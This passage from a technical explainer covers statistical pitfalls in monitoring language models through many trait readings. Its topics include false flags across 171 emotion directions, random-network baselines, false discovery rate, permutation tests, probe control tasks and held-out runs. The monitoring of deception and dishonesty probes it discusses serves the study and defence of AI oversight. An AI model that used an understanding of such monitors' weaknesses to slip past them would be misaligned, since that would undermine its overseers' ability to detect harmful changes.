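The checks above apply to one direction at a time. A developer who takes 171 readings after every training run also has to allow for chance, because some readings will look unusual even if the model has not changed.

Suppose the developer flags a reading whenever it passes a threshold that noise alone passes 5% of the time. With 171 readings, an unchanged model then produces 171 × 0.05 = 8.55 false flags on average. Correlation between the readings changes how the flags are distributed but not this average.

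| Noise in the 171 readings | Average false flags | Unchanged models with any flag | Average flags in those models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 8.55 | 99.98% | 8.6 |
| Nine groups of 19, identical within each group | 8.55 | 37% | 23 |
| Identical in all readings | 8.55 | 5% | 171 |

In the second case, most unchanged models have no flags, and the rest have at least 19. Someone who saw "afraid", "terrified" and 17 similar emotions rise together might treat them as 19 separate pieces of evidence that the model had become more fearful, when a single chance fluctuation had raised them all.

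Averaging readings removes little noise even when the noise is only partly correlated. If 20 readings have equally large noise with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the variance of their average is (1 + 19 × 0.8)/20 = 0.81 times the variance of a single reading. Averaging about 1.2 independent readings would reduce the variance by the same amount.

Repeated checks increase the number of false flags. Each fine-tuning run by Nghiem and colleagues had 13 checkpoints. Reading 171 emotions at each checkpoint would give 2,223 readings per run and, at a 5% false-positive rate, about 111 false flags.

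### The dead salmon and the random network

Brain researchers have the same problem with MRI scans, which divide the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest at each of 8,064 voxels, using a threshold of p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect.

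Sixteen voxels passed, some of them in a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight on average. The researchers had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives tended to cluster, as with the grouped emotions above. Once they corrected for the number of voxels, none passed, even when they allowed an error rate of 25%.

Tests need a correction even at a strict threshold, because the number of false positives still grows with the number of tests. At p < 0.001, a scan of 15,000 voxels produces 15 false positives on average, and a scan of 45,000 produces 45. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues report that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* made no correction.

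*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film reviews through it. They computed principal components of the activations at each layer. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

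These correlations are individually weak, and according to the paper, a correction should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives each word its own vector. The average of the vectors in a review therefore depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn that reviews with "awful" in them are usually negative. The probe detects sentiment even though the network has not learned to represent it.

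The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail. The table applies them to trait readings.

| Failure | Example in trait monitoring | Does correcting for many tests help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Noise pushes some of 171 readings past the threshold | Yes, if the noise estimate includes differences between training seeds |
| Misspecification | No single direction fits the concept well | No |
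| Non-identifiability | Different directions for a trait pass the same tests | No |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A "desperate" reading follows the situation in the text, but a developer takes it as the model's disposition | No |

For the mismatch between measure and claim, the paper recommends comparing the trained network with randomised ones. The researchers trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies with new random weights, this time using 1,000 reviews. They computed:

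p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, though the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives random processing.

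A third test shows that learned structure can pass. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Before the first layer, the probe explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers the difference was small, but at about 25 standard deviations it was not due to chance.

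Nobody seems to have run this test on a full set of trait directions. A "desperate" direction built in a random network might well distinguish stories about evictions from stories about picnics. Hollowell found that much of the valence axis in Gemma was already present before the first layer, which suggests that the words in the stories would account for part of any such direction.

### A fixed list and the false discovery rate

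The first remedy is to write down the traits, layer, prompts and threshold before looking at the results. An honesty reading with p = 0.001 meets the Bonferroni cutoff for seven traits (0.05/7 ≈ 0.007) but not the cutoff for 171 (about 0.0003). A developer who scans 171 traits, then reports seven and uses the cutoff for seven, would wrongly count that reading as significant.

Careful researchers can disagree about which tests to count when correcting for multiple tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity, used a main list of 95 tests, of which 63 remained significant after correction. The researchers also tried lists of 153 and 27 tests. Of 17 headline conclusions, 12 were the same with all three lists and five depended on which list they used.

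The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, which is stricter than a developer needs when many traits have changed. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. This rate is the share of flags that are false, averaged over many uses of the procedure, with the share counted as zero when there are no flags.

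To keep the rate below 5% with m tests, an analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The analyst then flags the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff, along with all the smaller ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05. The five smallest were:

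| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | False discovery rate cutoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

All the larger p-values also exceed their cutoffs. Bonferroni therefore keeps three results, and the new procedure keeps those three plus the difference in deaths.

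If no trait has changed, every flag is false, so the procedure raises a flag in at most 5% of unchanged models. If many traits have changed, it allows a few false flags among the true ones, which suits a developer who wants a list of traits to investigate. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the procedure this way to decide which of a language model's preferences are coherent. But the 5% is an average, and with grouped emotions one run may have 19 false flags and the next several runs none.

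The original proof assumes independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends it to tests with positive dependence, such as normally distributed readings without negative correlations. The 171 emotion readings do not meet this condition because their vectors add up to zero, so when some readings rise by chance, others must fall. For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli give a stricter version that divides the permitted rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/171, or about 5.7. This lowers the permitted rate from 5% to 0.9%, so the developer would miss more real changes.

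### A permutation test on the largest reading

A developer can avoid this loss by using a permutation test to measure the effect of the correlations directly. The developer shuffles the data's labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as large as the real one. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes the method for brain images.

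Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model on suspect data and three on harmless data, then measures three traits in each copy. The developer scales the measurements so that all three traits have the same spread.

| Run | Training data | Dishonesty | Desperation | Panic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Suspect | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | Suspect | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Suspect | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| D | Harmless | 2 | 5 | 4 |
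| E | Harmless | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| F | Harmless | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The mean dishonesty reading is 5 in the suspect runs and 2 in the harmless ones, a difference of 3. The difference is 1 for desperation and panic.

If the training data made no difference, any three of the six runs could equally well have been the suspect ones. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only the real choice, A, B and C, gives a dishonesty difference as large as 3. For dishonesty alone, then, p = 1/20 = 0.05, which just meets the threshold for a flag.

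To correct for testing three traits, the developer recomputes all three differences for each of the 20 choices and records only the largest. The largest difference reaches 3 for the real choice and for the choice of A, B and D, where desperation and panic both have a difference of 3. The corrected p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so the dishonesty result no longer passes.

A Bonferroni correction would have given 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The permutation test is less strict here because desperation and panic are correlated and reach their largest difference for the same choice of runs, so that choice counts only once. The procedure is the same with 171 emotions, and Winkler and colleagues point out that it needs no further assumptions.

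All the readings from a run have to stay together when the developer shuffles the labels. Shuffling each trait separately would destroy the correlations between traits, which the test is meant to preserve. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another paper on brain scans, shuffles complete images for the same reason.

The developer must also shuffle units that would be interchangeable if the training data had no effect. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so shuffling them individually would make the differences between runs look more significant than they are. The developer should shuffle whole runs instead, and only within each model if the runs come from several models. If each suspect run has a harmless partner with the same seed, the developer can also flip the sign of the difference within some of the pairs, which gives 32 possible combinations of signs for five pairs.

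With six runs, three of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however large the change. With eight runs, four of each kind, there are 70 ways to choose which runs belong to which kind, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

Twenty runs can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and researchers usually draw a random sample of these splits. Suppose b of m random splits give a result at least as large as the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) recommends reporting a p-value of (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, and shows that reporting b/m produces too many false positives.

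The difference matters most when there are many tests. In the paper's example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will have b = 0, so b/m gives them a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. With 171 emotions and 100 shuffles, b/m would give one or two p-values of zero even if the model had not changed.

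With the right formula, 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/101. A single emotion would need at least 3,419 shuffles to pass the Bonferroni cutoff. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) notes the same problem for tests that refit a model for every comparison, where each extra shuffle takes a lot of computation. Testing only the largest reading avoids this problem, since 19 shuffles are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

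### Random directions and control tasks

Shuffling the training labels tests whether two groups of runs differ, but not whether the labelled directions matter. A developer can test that by comparing the labelled directions with random ones, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

Independent random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, whereas trait directions overlap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a cheap alternative, which is to apply a random rotation R to the activations. If the trait direction d stays fixed, the reading of a rotated activation is:

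(Rx) · d = x · (Rᵀd)

Rotating the activations is equivalent to rotating all the trait directions the other way, which gives a random trait set with the same Gram matrix as the real one. However, if the developer trains a new linear probe after the rotation, it can learn the rotated direction and will score as well as before.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline, because activations vary much less along most of them than along trait directions. Dividing each reading by its normal standard deviation removes that difference in scale. Directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as verbosity, are a stricter baseline.

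A trained probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

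| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

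*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that did well on a control task with random word labels, scoring 74.5%, although other tests showed that the probe learned little by itself. The control task requires each word's identity, which the activations contain. Low selectivity may therefore be due to the activations as well as the probe.

To check a deception probe, a developer could give each scenario a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and test both probes on new replies to the same scenarios. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first may only be recognising scenarios, and the developer should test it on scenarios it wasn't trained on.

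*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. The researchers trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

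The same control would help with the deception probes that detected instructions. If a developer shuffles the labels only among replies to the same system prompt, a probe that detects only the prompt will score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

If a developer scans 171 independent readings of an unchanged model and picks the one that has risen most, that reading will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations above normal. In a new run of the same kind, it will on average be normal.

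Correcting for 171 tests limits how often a chance reading counts as a discovery, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of a change that passes the test. Bennett and colleagues make this distinction for brain scans, where researchers selected voxels for high correlation with behaviour and then reported that correlation. The remedy is to choose the reading on one part of the data and measure the size of its change on another.

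For a monitor, separate data should come from new training runs, because new prompts on the same checkpoints would repeat any chance effects of the training seed. The interaction study mentioned above likewise tests its findings on a separately trained model, because the two models fit independent noise.

Splitting the data makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose one of 171 readings really rises, by 4 standard deviations when measured on all the runs. With a Bonferroni correction, the developer detects the change 71% of the time. If the developer instead uses half the runs to choose the five largest readings and the other half to test those five, the change is only 2.8 standard deviations in each half, and the detection rate falls to about 56%. Testing every reading on all the data is therefore better when the list of readings is fixed. Splitting is more useful when nobody can count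 the alternatives, for instance because a researcher tried several layers and rewrote the prompts until a direction worked.

Developers can still run exploratory scans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. In a scan of 171 emotions, one or two would reach p = 0.01 by chance. If "vindictive" does, the result justifies a follow-up test but is no evidence that the model has become vindictive. The test would be to train new copies, take only the "vindictive" reading, and check whether the copies' replies are vindictive.

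An alarm needs a known error rate, so the developer has to fix the trigger before monitoring begins and calibrate it on harmless runs. The alarm indicates only that a run differs from harmless ones, so pausing the run to investigate may be sensible even if the flagged trait turns out to be the wrong explanation.

### A single axis chosen after the results

A summary axis gives one reading, which needs no correction only if the developer chose the axis in advance. Suppose a developer tested all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B at a 5% threshold and reported whichever gave the clearest result. If the noise in the layers were independent, the developer would wrongly find a change in 74% of unchanged models. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but trying several sets of prompts would raise it.

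A permutation test can account for these choices. The developer shuffles the run labels, repeats the entire search for the best layer and prompts, and records the best result. After many shuffles, the developer compares the original best result with the recorded ones. Testing only the chosen layer on shuffled labels is not enough because it leaves out the search.

Lu and colleagues chose the Assistant Axis partly because the default assistant was at one end of the first component in their three models. That finding helped to select the axis, so it isn't independent evidence for it. The link between low readings and harmful answers is better evidence, because those answers weren't used to build the axis.

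Names that researchers choose after seeing the results are harder to correct for, because nobody can list all the names they might have chosen. Even a random ordering of 275 roles may have a few roles at each end that seem to share a theme. A test like that of Qin and colleagues, in which people sort the roles without seeing the results, is more convincing if it uses roles that played no part in choosing the name.
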